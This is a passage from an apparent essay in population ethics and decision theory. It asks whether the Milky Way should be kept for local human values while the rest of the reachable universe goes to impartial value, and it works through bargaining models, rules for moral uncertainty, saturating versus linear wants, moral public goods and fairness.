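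Most real cases would lie between these extremes. The table shows the Nash solution when the impartial side has a given share of power. This share can be either its chance of winning a contest for everything or the share of both regions it would get without a deal. The two are equivalent here because both sides' values are linear.

| Impartial side's share of power | Its share of distant resources if the local side gives them a weight of 1 | Its share if the local side gives them a weight of 100 |
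|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 100%, and all the near resources | 100%, and all the near resources |

If the local side hardly cares about distant galaxies, the balance of power matters very little. The impartial side needs only about 2% of the power to get the whole outer region. Even with 1% it gets about half, because its 1% of the near resources is worth as much to the local side as the entire outer region. This supports Forethought's claim that a small minority could end up with most of the galaxies. If the local side wants the galaxies too, the impartial side's share of them is only about one and a half times its share of power, until it has them all.

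Very little power can also be enough to secure the preserve. For a total utilitarian, a 1 in 10 billion chance of losing 20 billion galaxies is as bad as losing two galaxies for certain, so they would be better off giving up the Milky Way to remove that chance. If the outer region is worth 20 billion times as much as the Milky Way to the impartial side, the Nash solution gives the local side the whole galaxy as long as its chance of winning a fight is at least about 1 in 10 billion. At 1 in 20 billion, the local side would get about half the galaxy, and its share would shrink proportionally at lower chances.

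It is hard to imagine being so sure of victory in a real war, but the impartial side might be able to wait until it controlled every factory and spacecraft, and then it would have nothing left to insure against. The argument also relies on the impartial side taking tiny probabilities completely seriously. If it did, it could end up buying off every group with the slightest chance of causing trouble, which would encourage threats.

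The two sides might also not compete at all. If the local side doesn't want distant galaxies, it may stay at home while the total utilitarians leave. Each side then has 100 without any agreement, and no deal could improve on this for both. Carlsmith's view that distant galaxies belong to nobody makes this a natural starting point. The division would happen, but the local side would have nothing to trade, because it would only be giving up galaxies it was never going to use. Victoria would have the same problem if Paul had been about to become a vegetarian anyway. People who want a binding promise to leave the Milky Way alone would have to offer something else in return.

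### Where the shares of power come from

Moral trade begins with whatever each side already has, or could take, and improves on that by both sides' standards. The gain to both sides does not show that either should have its share, any more than it would for two burglars who agree that one takes the paintings and the other takes the silver.

Tomasik accepts this. He writes that people may feel everyone deserves an equal say, but compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". If the animal welfarists in his example have only a 20% chance of winning against the ecologists, the Nash solution gives the animal welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Both do better than the 20 and 80 they could expect from fighting, but the animal welfarists get much less than they would with even odds, even though their arguments about suffering are just as good.

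People who expect a bargain weighted by power have a reason to compete for power beforehand. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that different groups might control parts of space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Slightly increasing the influence of better moral views before then could therefore make the very long-term future slightly better. But groups with worse views have just as much reason to seek influence. Even if a deal prevented a war over galaxies, people could still fight over elections, money and control of technology in the decades before the deal.

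People with no power may be left out. Someone who will be born in the preserve in a million years cannot take part in the negotiations, and neither can the minds that will live in the outer region. Ord admits that a moral trade is not guaranteed to improve the world, because it only has to be better according to the views of those who make it. He thinks harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, but this is less reassuring when most of those affected do not exist yet.

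Minds that cannot bargain for themselves might get some protection from people who care about them. Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space, but he is willing to let others do it and hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against suffering. Forethought similarly argues that even if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who did care could bargain for large improvements, as long as these required few resources. But this protection depends on how much power the advocates have rather than on how much the minds themselves stand to lose.

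Bargaining can give two groups a strong reason to divide the cosmos if both have some power, especially if the local side has little interest in distant galaxies. It does not determine how much power each group should have had. Total utilitarians who already controlled everything would need a different reason to spare the Milky Way, such as the rights of the people living there or doubt about their own theory.

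## Whether moral uncertainty justifies the division

Suppose one ruler controls everything spacecraft could reach and has nobody to bargain with, but is unsure which moral theory is right. Her credence, or degree of confidence, is 60% in a theory of impartial value and 40% in a theory of local human values. Learning more about stars or machines will not settle which theory is right, and she has to decide what to do with the galaxies while she is still unsure.

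On the local theory, the Milky Way is worth 100 points and the outer region 1, as in the bargaining model, and on the impartial theory these values are reversed. On either theory, getting everything is worth 101 points and dividing the cosmos by place is worth 100.

### Backing the likelier theory

The simplest rule, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most likely. The ruler would then convert all 20 billion galaxies, including the Milky Way. If her credences were reversed, she would give every galaxy to local values.

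The result depends on how the ruler counts theories. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines someone with 1% credence in each of 98 theories on which option A is best and option B is worst, and 2% in a single theory on which the reverse is true. Under this rule, that person should choose B, despite being 98% sure that it is the worst option. Similarly, if the ruler noticed that her impartial theory was really three theories with different accounts of wellbeing, and gave each of them 20%, local values would become her favourite and would determine how the galaxies are used. Another rule, My Favourite Option, avoids this problem by choosing the option most likely to be best, but with 60% credence in impartial value and 40% in local values, the ruler should still convert everything.

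Both rules also ignore how much she would lose by being wrong. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) discusses a well-known puzzle about a flood that threatens a hundred miners, who are all in one of two equally likely shafts. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and blocking neither leaves ten to die. Blocking neither is clearly the sensible choice, even though it is certain to be worse than blocking the right shaft.

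Dividing the cosmos could make sense for the same reason, even though it is second best on both theories. Bostrom's decision-maker knew which theory was true, but the ruler has to allow for a 40% chance that converting the Milky Way would be a disaster.

### The theory with the most at stake

The most popular rule that takes the stakes into account is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). For each option, the ruler multiplies its value on each theory by her credence in that theory, then adds the results. Converting everything scores 0.6 × 101 = 60.6, and giving everything to local values scores 0.4 × 101 = 40.4. The division scores 100, far more than either.

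This calculation assumes that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on the other. Suppose instead that an impartial point is worth k local points. Converting the Milky Way would then gain 0.6k and lose 0.4 × 100 = 40, so she should do it if k is more than about 67. She should give the outer region to impartial value unless k is below 1/150. The division is best for any k between 1/150 and about 67.

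To estimate k, the ruler could look for something on which the theories agree. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) calls this method content-based. Suppose a good human life has the same value on both theories, which differ only over who else counts. On Häggström's figures, the Milky Way could support 10^24 people or 10^45 happier beings, so the ruler should convert the galaxy if her credence in impartial value is more than about 1 in 10^21. Her credence is 60%, which is also far above the threshold of about 1 in a trillion implied by Arbital's lower estimate of the number of minds.

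Greaves and Ord say that a theory "overpowers" its rivals when it determines the choice in this way despite a low credence. In one of their examples, humanity could settle 100,000 planets, each with a tenth of Earth's population living half as well for 200,000 years, but quality of life on Earth would be 10% lower for a century. If Earth's population at its present standard of living produces one unit of value a year, the loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units and the gain is 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 200,000 = 1 billion units. Someone who otherwise believes that only existing people matter should therefore favour settlement if her credence in the total view is more than about 1 in 100 million.

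The total view outweighs its rivals in such cases because value on that view keeps growing with the population, while on most rival theories the possible loss has a ceiling. Saturating local values have such a ceiling, so they take few resources to satisfy in a bargain but are easy to outweigh here. A rival theory can avoid being outweighed only if the loss it counts also grows without limit, as it would for someone who valued each additional untouched galaxy as much as the last.

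Many people would call this fanatical. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) describes a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but devotes her life to them because there are 10^19 of them. Greaves and Ord reply that it makes sense to insure a house even though it will probably never burn down. They also say that nobody who knows the state of population ethics should have much less than 1% credence in the total view, and that in their realistic examples the total view overturns only mild preferences. That last defence does not apply to the preserve, because most people would find converting the Milky Way with everyone in it repugnant. Greaves and Ord accept that someone might reasonably reject the whole rule because of overpowering, though they see few developed alternatives.

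### Putting the theories on an equal scale

The ruler could instead use range normalisation, which rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on each. In this model, that makes a point worth the same on both theories, so the division is again the best option. *Stratified Utopia* claims that range normalisation and a similar method based on variance both favour a division by place, and that claim is correct in this model.

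Even with normalisation, a tiny credence can decide the outcome. If the outer region is worth 20 billion times as much as the Milky Way on the impartial theory, a credence of about 1 in 20 billion in local values is enough to save the Milky Way. Anyone who rejected the previous rule as fanatical has reason to be wary of this one too.

The result also depends on which options she considers together. Suppose she has already converted the outer region and now has to decide only about the Milky Way. Converting it is the best remaining option on one theory and the worst on the other. Rescaling makes the gap between converting and keeping it the same on both theories, so she should convert it, because she has 60% credence in the theory that favours converting and 40% in the other. Greaves and Ord count this dependence as a formal problem, and note that the alternative, rescaling across all possible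 options, is hard to define precisely. Range normalisation therefore protects the preserve only if she rejects Häggström's advice to judge the choice about the Milky Way by itself.

### Dividing by credence and then trading

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a more ordinary problem, in which Jane wants to give away her fortune but cannot decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and each rates its favoured charity five times as highly per dollar as the other charity. If she put the theories on one scale and maximised expected value, she would give everything to deworming. They think she should instead split the money 60–40, following a principle they call Proportionality. They say that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna appear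 to follow it in giving away billions of dollars.

Lloyd turns the principle into a kind of market. Each theory has an imaginary owner, who starts with a share of every kind of resource equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The owners may then trade. In the ruler's case, the impartial owner starts with 60 billion of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars and 12 billion of the 20 billion other galaxies. The local owner starts with the remaining 40 billion stars and 8 billion galaxies.

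| | Milky Way | Outer region | Value on the local theory | Value on the impartial theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 40% local, 60% impartial | 40% local, 60% impartial | 40.4 | 60.6 |
| After trade | All local | All impartial | 100 | 100 |

The local owner gives up 8 billion galaxies, worth 0.4 points to her, and receives 60 billion stars, worth 60 points. The impartial owner gives up 0.6 points and gains 40. The original shares were not based on location, but this one exchange turns them into a division by location.

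Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution to choose among possible deals, with the holdings before trade as the disagreement point. The solution selects exactly this exchange. Credence now has the role that power had in bargains between people, so a credence of about 2% is again enough for either owner to get all of the region she cares about most. A total utilitarian with complete power but slight doubts would therefore have a reason to spare the Milky Way.

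Lloyd prefers another way to choose a deal, because the Nash solution cannot handle some theories with unusual attitudes to risk. Lloyd takes the deals that both owners would accept and that leave no further gains from trade, orders them from one owner's favourite to the other's, and chooses the middle one. For the ruler, the result depends on how she measures the middle. If she counts shares of each region, the impartial owner gets the whole outer region and about a tenth of the Milky Way. If she counts galaxies, the local owner keeps the Milky Way and gets about 4 billion other galaxies. Lloyd adopts this method only tentatively, but trade clearly does not have to leave the local owner with exactly one galaxy.

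Lloyd also considers whether it is worth giving up resources to have an infallible oracle reveal the true theory. Each owner is certain that the oracle would confirm her own theory, so she would give up as much as she would gain from getting all the resources. After the division, the impartial owner has only the Milky Way left to gain. Since about three galaxies become unreachable every year, she should not delay the spacecraft by even one year to hear the answer. Finding out what impartial value consists of could justify a much longer delay.

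All of this assumes that giving up the Milky Way would be wrong on the local theory. If the theory only permits people to keep it, the ruler's doubts count against the preserve. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could buy his dream car or give the money to save a child's life. He thinks the gift is probably optional, but he has some credence in a utilitarian theory on which refusing would be seriously wrong. Both theories permit giving, so it looks like the only safe choice, however small that credence is. Kaczmarek and colleagues' own approach allows George to keep the share of the money that matches his credence in the more lenient theory, or to give it all away. The ruler could likewise keep 40% of the Milky Way or none of it. This applies mainly to the galaxy's empty star systems, since hardly anyone thinks sparing the people on Earth is optional.

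### Whether value has a common scale

Maximising expected value requires an exchange rate between moral theories, and Lloyd doubts that one exists even between total and average utilitarianism. Suppose the population rises from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness matters as much as a unit of average happiness, the gain under total utilitarianism is 12 billion times the loss under average utilitarianism, which seems absurd. A different rate would avoid that result but give equally absurd answers in other cases, such as one where a billion extra people lower the average by 0.1%.

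Lloyd also discusses an example from MacAskill and colleagues that supports the opposite conclusion. Two forms of utilitarianism agree about human happiness, but only one also counts animals. Saving a human life seems obviously worth the same on both. Lloyd replies that the theory that leaves out animals arguably gives people more weight, because on that theory nothing else can outweigh them.

The ruler's theories have even less in common. On the impartial theory, a farmer's daughter matters as much as any other being with the same wellbeing, while on the local theory she is irreplaceable. The content-based argument for converting the Milky Way assumes that her life has the same value on both theories, which is not obvious.

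Refusing to compare theories also has a drawback. Lloyd admits that if everything became a hundred times more important according to one theory, the owners would still make the same trades, just as absolute stakes don't affect a Nash bargain between people. Häggström would regard that as a serious defect.

This repeats the dispute over fractions and absolute amounts. Range normalisation and bargaining measure the loss of the Milky Way as a fraction of what is at stake on the impartial theory, while content-based comparison counts the missing beings. The miners puzzle does not help the ruler choose between these measures, because everyone in it counts lives.

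### Whether the rules were chosen for their results

If the ruler adopts a rule because it spares the Milky Way, the rule gives her no additional reason to spare it. But the bargaining rules have other origins. According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom and Ord proposed a parliament of moral theories in 2009, five years before Bostrom described the preserve in *Superintelligence*. Kaczmarek and colleagues say the intuition about splitting donations inspired their theory, which they also value because it avoids fanaticism and comparisons between theories.

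That intuition may not be reliable. Lloyd notes that people offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while people offered the reverse often put in only one-fifth. They seem to split their money out of habit, and the same habit could lead people to split donations between moral theories. Lloyd finds the intuition about moral theories much more robust on reflection, but someone who does not share it has little reason to start with proportional holdings.

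Some details of the rules are indeed chosen for the results they give. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories do not literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree (the disagreement point). The two suggest choosing whichever disagreement point produces a satisfactory theory. One candidate is a lottery in which each theory's chance of controlling everything equals the credence in it, and in the ruler's case this leads to the division. Another is the outcome if she does nothing. Suppose people would then live in the Milky Way and the outer region would be empty. The local theory would already have its 100 points, so its representative would demand something in return for agreeing to any change. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of the Nash solution, which weights each theory by its credence, the local theory would keep the Milky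 Way and also get 8 billion distant galaxies. These would add only 0.4 points to its score but would have been worth 40 to the impartial theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also raise the "problem of small worlds". In their example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between common-sense morality, on which the first decision matters far more, and total utilitarianism, on which the second does. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each theory settles the decision that matters more on it. If they bargain over each decision separately, Jenny should toss a coin for each. For the ruler, separate bargains over the two regions would give the impartial theory 60% of each region, or a 60% chance of getting each one whole, and no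 trade would create a preserve.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should cover any plan the person can adopt at the time. The ruler can adopt a plan for both regions at once, so she should consider them together. This general principle is reasonable, but it would not help her if she had already settled the outer region before thinking about the Milky Way. Lloyd's approach would help, because it is based on what the owners would have agreed to if they had traded over the whole series of decisions from the start. But it recalculates their holdings from her current credences, so the preserve would lose its protection if she lost all confidence in local values.

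In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of expected value with normalised scales. In the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the choice between the two an open question. The ruler would not need to settle it if she considered both regions together, because she would keep a preserve under either rule. She would lose the preserve only if she thought that value on the two theories could be compared being by being.

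## Whether people would want distant resources too

The unsure ruler's calculations and the division in the bargaining model both depended on the local side caring very little about other galaxies. If ordinary human wants keep growing with the resources available, the arguments from trade and from moral uncertainty both weaken.

### Contentment near home

Many of the things people care about most are particular people and places, and extra space is no substitute for them. *Stratified Utopia* gives the examples of Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges. A pilgrim who wants to bathe in the Ganges would not accept even a perfect copy of the river in Andromeda, and a distant galaxy does not help a mother who wants to be with her daughter on Earth.

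Comfort also seems to level off as resources grow. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* tells well-off people in Silicon Valley to stop worrying about falling behind future oligarchs, since their worst case is "owning a terraformed moon" in a philanthropist's galaxy. Someone who would be happy with a moon has no obvious use for two and a half galaxies, one person's equal share of what spacecraft could reach.

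The claim that ordinary wants saturate rests partly on introspection. *Stratified Utopia* acknowledges that this may be unreliable, because people think differently about remote, abstract things than about decisions they actually face. A man may never think about the field behind his house until somebody asks him to sign it away. People might likewise find that they want distant galaxies once someone offers to trade for them.

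### Wants that keep growing

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* replies to a scenario in which rich people buy up other people's galaxies. It argues that more luxury adds little, as with a second mansion, but that more energy could keep extending a person's life. A thousand galaxies contain about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one and could support about 1,000 times as many years of life, so on this view people who sell their galaxies are agreeing to die sooner.

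They could still live for an extremely long time. An equal share of the Milky Way for everyone now alive would be about twelve stars each. On Arbital's rough estimate, these would supply enough energy for 10^26 years of human experience for every year they shone. An equal share of the outer region would add at least 10 billion times as much, so someone who valued every additional year equally would want it as badly as a total utilitarian would.

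Few people seem to value years in that way. Someone who did would give up a guaranteed thousand years of happy life for a 51% chance of two thousand and a 49% chance of dying tomorrow. But a person can value each extra year less than the last and still want more. Suppose a woman gains equally from every tenfold increase in her years. If her twelve stars shine for 10 billion years, as the Sun should, they give her about 34 tenfold increases over an ordinary lifespan, and her share of the outer region would add at least ten more. She would not give those galaxies away, though she wouldn't fight a war for them.

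Other personal wants could also be linear. Forethought mentions people who might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or build ever more shrines to their own image. *Stratified Utopia* makes the case for saturation, but its author, replying to a reader, imagines everyone staying on Earth while millions of their copies live in space. If people cared about those copies as they care about themselves, their self-interest would extend well beyond the preserve.

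Some people mainly want to have more than others. According to *Open Thread 415*, a neighbour with "a 20% bigger moon" might annoy people even if everyone was far richer than today. *Stratified Utopia* replies that people show off with expensive things, not large ones, and that distant galaxies would be cheap because there are so many of them. A flat overlooking Central Park impresses more people than a thousand acres of tundra. A race for galaxies would also use up resources without changing who was ahead, so all the rivals would benefit from calling it off, though they might fail to agree to do so in an open market or a war. Wealth is also only one source of status. *Open Thread 415* mentions Malala Yousafzai and the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger, whom people do not admire for what they own.

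People could even end up competing for galaxies they don't want. If someone tells a superintelligent AI agent to make as much money as possible, it may keep acquiring galaxies long after its owner has run out of things to buy. This might not do much harm, since the agent would sell to the highest bidder, and total utilitarians could still buy the galaxies at a higher price. An agent told to acquire as much territory as possible and never sell would be a more serious obstacle.

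### Values that change

People whose wants saturate today might come to want distant resources after long reflection. No place or time is special in physics, and *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people who took this to heart might become less attached to their own part of the universe. People who spent a lot of time with AI systems might also come to care about digital minds, and the outer region has room for vastly more of those than the preserve does.

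But people can accept an argument and still not act on it. Forethought describes someone who is buying their partner a birthday present, but who suspects that countless years of ethical reflection would leave no reason to put the partner's interests above anybody else's. Most people would buy the present anyway. *Stratified Utopia* similarly expects that people who wish to protect their families would resist any reflection that threatened to weaken that wish.

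Reflection also might not lead everyone to the same view. Forethought compares people to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions. They are still close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Two people who came to care about scale could therefore want to fill the galaxies with completely different things.

Competition might change the balance of values even if nobody changes their mind. *Stratified Utopia* cites Robin Hanson's argument that those who plan for the distant future will eventually outcompete those who do not. Suppose one family's fortune grows by 5% a year and another's by 4%, because the second family spends a little more. After a thousand years, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's will have grown about 14,000-fold. A thousand years is a negligible delay in settling the galaxies, so putting off the division would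 leave plenty of time for this effect. But patience is compatible with almost any aim, as Forethought points out, so the patient family might want to build shrines rather than promote impartial value.

### What great wealth would pay for

Even if nobody's values changed, people could spend most of their money on wants that do not saturate as they grew richer. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) includes a simple model of this. A woman gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on ordinary comforts, and 0.025y from spending y dollars on something she values linearly, such as simulated copies of herself. Another dollar of comforts is worth 1/(2√x) to her, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. She therefore spends her first 400 dollars on comforts and everything after that on copies. Comforts take up 80% of her spending if she has 500 dollars, but only 0.04% if she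 has a million.

Anyone who watched her spend the 500 dollars would conclude that her wants were mostly ordinary and easy to satisfy. People's present behaviour may be just as misleading about what they would do with galaxies, since nobody has yet been rich enough for a weak linear want to determine most of their spending.

Existing billionaires offer a partial test. Forethought puts their total wealth at around 16 trillion dollars, which would earn about 800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around 50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If altruism took over once extra wealth stopped adding much comfort, we would expect them to give much more. Perhaps they are still not rich enough, or their linear wants are for power and prestige.

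Forethought expects people whose wants saturate to sell most of their resources to people whose wants are linear, partly because people with saturating wants are more cautious. Distant galaxies might already be inhabited, so cautious owners would prefer a guaranteed share near Earth. This supports the view that people with local values will give up the outer region, but the buyers need not be impartial. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If altruists were 1% of the population, about 90% of the people who wanted ever more galaxies would want them for non-altruistic reasons.

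Another argument for linear preferences applies only to impartial values. Even if the total value of the universe rises more slowly as good things are added, our own contribution may be so small compared with everything else that each part of it counts almost equally. An impartial person therefore has a reason to keep wanting more galaxies. The argument does not apply to the farmer, because his wish to keep his land does not depend on how many farms there are elsewhere.

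### Trade between people who all want more

If two people both want as many galaxies as possible and don't care where they are, neither gains by swapping a near one for a far one. They can gain only by finding a use for the galaxies that serves them both, like the earlier example of beings who are both blissful and wise. But if each owns one galaxy, even a use that is perfect on both views would only double what each gets. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred people would need a single use that is close to ideal on a hundred different views, and Forethought doubts that such a use usually exists.

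In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gives the example of two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best. Suppose each controls half the galaxies and thinks the other's favourite experience is a tenth as valuable as their own. Without a deal, each gets 50% of the most value they could have, plus 5% from the other's half. A compromise experience would have to be more than 55% as good as the ideal on both views to be worth making. MacAskill guesses there is probably no such experience, because the best experiences are likely to be far better than those that fall slightly short.

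People with similar values may therefore have less to offer each other than people with very different ones. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably make a better deal with Claudia than with each other, since nobody can worship both gods at once. The Milky Way trade is an unusually favourable case because one group wants a particular place and the other wants a large quantity of resources.

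### A good that everyone values a little

*Moral public goods are a big deal* proposes a different kind of deal for people who value resources linearly. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of their own life or with something they all value, such as hedonium or civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and places almost no value on anyone else's copies.

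Suppose a galaxy devoted to the shared good is worth 1 to each owner. If all the owners use what they own to please themselves, each gets 1,000. If they all produce the shared good, each gets 1 from every galaxy, or 1,000,000 in total. Each is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become any less selfish.

*On owning galaxies* argues that it shows a lack of imagination to expect property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence and extend to galaxies. But the example does not require private ownership, since the same deal would be possible if a million people had equal votes on what to do with a million galaxies.

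Forethought calls the shared good a moral public good, because people want it to exist for moral reasons and benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it. The idea goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote of poverty relief in 1962 that "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays". Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant's welfare as for a noble's. But each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving away a dollar is worth only one cent to him. If a tax makes every noble give a dollar, the peasants get 1,000 dollars, which is worth 10 dollars to each noble, so nobles who would refuse to donate would still vote for the tax.

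Forethought also works through a case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion in total. As in the earlier model, each person values comforts at √x and copies at 0.025y. They also get 5 × 10^-12 for every dollar anyone spends on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Spent on comforts | Spent on copies | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 400 dollars | Almost all of it | 0 |
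| 10 billion people acting separately | 4 trillion dollars | 96 trillion dollars | 0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | 1 trillion dollars | 0 | 99 trillion dollars |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives comes with a dollar from everybody else. The 10 billion dollars are worth 10^10 × 5 × 10^-12 = 0.05 to each of them, twice as much as a dollar's worth of copies. So they spend nothing on copies and cut their spending on comforts from 400 dollars per person to 100.

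The gain here is much smaller than in the example with a million galaxies. Each person's total value nearly doubles, from 260 to 505. The gain is roughly the number of people who take part divided by how strongly each prefers their own copies. A million people with a preference of a thousand to one gain a thousandfold, while 10 billion people with a preference of 5 billion to one gain about twofold. With that preference, the deal would not be worth making for fewer than 5 billion people. Forethought thinks that preferences of a few thousand or a few million to one are quite plausible, and that a few billion to one is somewhat plausible.

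### Getting people to pay

Each of the million owners would do even better if only the others produced the shared good. An owner who fills one galaxy with copies while the other 999,999 galaxies produce the shared good gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, which is 999 more than by cooperating. Since every owner has the same incentive, they may all choose copies, leaving no galaxies for the shared good.

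The owners could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them join, but one stubborn person could block it. A contract that needs only 90% of them is less fragile, but it gives people a reason to stay out and hope that enough others sign. Forethought models a population of 100 million who each value spending on the shared good at 0.001% of spending on themselves. If the contract succeeded, each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900, yet it would succeed only about once in 100,000 attempts. If people cared a hundred times more about the shared good, it would succeed 99% of the time.

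Superintelligent AI could make negotiations easier, but it might also give people new ways to avoid contributing. Someone who expected a deal to fund a shared good could alter his own mind so that he no longer cared about that good. The organisers would then have no reason to include him, and the others would still provide what he used to want. If everyone did this, there would be no deal, and nobody would care enough to regret it. The organisers could promise to require contributions from anyone who had ever cared, but people might alter themselves before the promise was made.

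Forethought therefore favours taxation, as long as many people share power and can vote on how to spend the money. Taxes have the drawback that people also pay for things they don't value. A government could not collect taxes from a galaxy 10 billion light years away, so it would have to decide how people may use such galaxies before the spacecraft left.

People might also contribute to the shared good without enforcement if they accept evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the universe contains huge numbers of distant agents who reason as we do, our choosing the shared good is evidence that they will choose it too, even though we can never contact them. Someone who accepts this cannot hope to hold back while the others contribute, because holding back is evidence that the others will too. Even a dictator with nobody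 on Earth to bargain with would therefore have a reason to contribute. But the theory is controversial, and the researchers who wrote the paper disagree about how large the effect would be.

### Where the result fails

The conclusion depends on people devoting more resources to a shared good when cooperation makes those resources achieve more, and they may not. Forethought notes that people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give much more of their income. If people set aside a fixed share for shared aims, cooperation will not change that share. If they set aside 6%, as today's billionaires do, shared aims would get 1.2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies, and people would use the rest for themselves.

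Sharing power widely can also reduce the resources that go to the shared good. Suppose one unit of resources satisfies a person's own wants, and people value the shared good so little that they satisfy themselves first even when everyone cooperates. A dictator with 1,000 units will keep one and give 999 to the shared good. A hundred people with ten units each will keep 100 and give 900. This difference would be negligible in a universe of 20 billion galaxies if each person needed only a planet or a star. It would matter if personal wants levelled off much more slowly and people could not cooperate, because satisfying a hundred people would then take far more resources than satisfying one.

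People may also share some aims with only part of humanity. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of spending on their own nation at 0.01 and a unit on the universal good at 0.0001. If a billion fellow nationalists each spend one unit on the nation, the total is worth 10 million to the nationalist, while one unit from each of 10 billion people for the universal good is worth only 1 million. The nationalist will therefore choose the nation, and the outer region could become a patchwork of national or religious projects. A deal is useful only when people's values partly overlap, because people with completely different values would have no shared good to fund and people with identical values wouldn't need a deal.

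### Distant space for shared human aims

Proposals to divide the cosmos usually give the outer region to impartial value on the grounds that people with local values have no use for it. In Forethought's example, the same people want a home near Earth, copies of themselves and, much less strongly, a good future for others. None of them needs to hold an impartial theory or be indifferent to distant galaxies. They may still use nearby resources for their own lives and distant ones for shared aims, but the boundary would then separate two kinds of wants within each person rather than two groups of people.

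Those shared aims might not involve optimisation at all. If most people mildly preferred an untouched universe, they could agree to leave distant galaxies alone. Forethought would see no value in that and would rather they used the galaxies for themselves, but someone who shared Rolston's respect for lifeless worlds would be delighted. People might also prefer to create happy beings much like humans, even if very different minds could get more wellbeing from the same resources. Forethought therefore suggests that which shared good people choose may matter more than how much they care about it.

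Total utilitarians might gain little from such an agreement. To them, a galaxy full of one man's happy copies is as good as a galaxy of equally happy strangers, so a deal that makes everyone else a thousand times better off could have no value. They would benefit only if the shared good produced more wellbeing than the copies it replaced. They would do much better by buying distant galaxies and filling them with hedonium, if the owners were still willing to sell.

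## Whether the division would be fair

An agreement can benefit everyone who signs it and still be unfair to one of them or to someone who had no say. A treaty that gave the Milky Way to local human values and everything else to impartial value could be unfair in both ways.

### One side gets almost all the stars

Suppose that 1% of people now alive, or 80 million, are total utilitarians. Under the treaty, each of them would control 250 galaxies, while everyone else would share the Milky Way, at about a dozen stars each. *Stratified Utopia* acknowledges something troubling in this, but argues that shares should be measured by how much each side values them. On its illustrative figures, people with local values think 1% of the cosmos is 99% as good as all of it, and the impartial side thinks the other 99% is also 99% as good as all of it, so neither makes an unreasonable sacrifice. The essay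 adds that theories equating value with something easy to measure, such as gold, land or labour, have a poor record, and that a "stellar theory of value" would probably do no better.

Counting stars is a bad way to judge whether some divisions are fair. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes environmentalists who keep Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. Giving the environmentalists half of those galaxies would not protect any more forests. A better test is whether anyone would prefer someone else's share. In the earlier bargaining model, the local side values the Milky Way at 100 and the outer region at 1, while the impartial side values them at 1 and 100, so neither would want to swap.

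But a division can pass this test even if nearly all the benefit goes to one side. Suppose everyone starts with an equal share of both regions, about a dozen nearby stars and two and a half distant galaxies each, and can trade in an open market. The 80 million utilitarians would own 1% of the Milky Way, or a billion stars. The other 99% of people value those billion stars about as much as the whole outer region, so competition between sellers would let the utilitarians buy everyone else's distant galaxies with them. Each seller would get an eighth of a star for two and a half galaxies. On the model's scale, the sellers' total value would rise from 99.99 to 100, and the utilitarians' from 1.01 to 100. If the sellers bargained as a group, they would keep almost half the outer region under the Nash solution.

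The market result may be unfair even though the sellers were glad to make the trade. A man dying of thirst would gladly swap his house for a bottle of water, but few of us would call that a fair price. The sellers here are not desperate, which makes their case much less troubling, but they get very little for something the buyers want badly.

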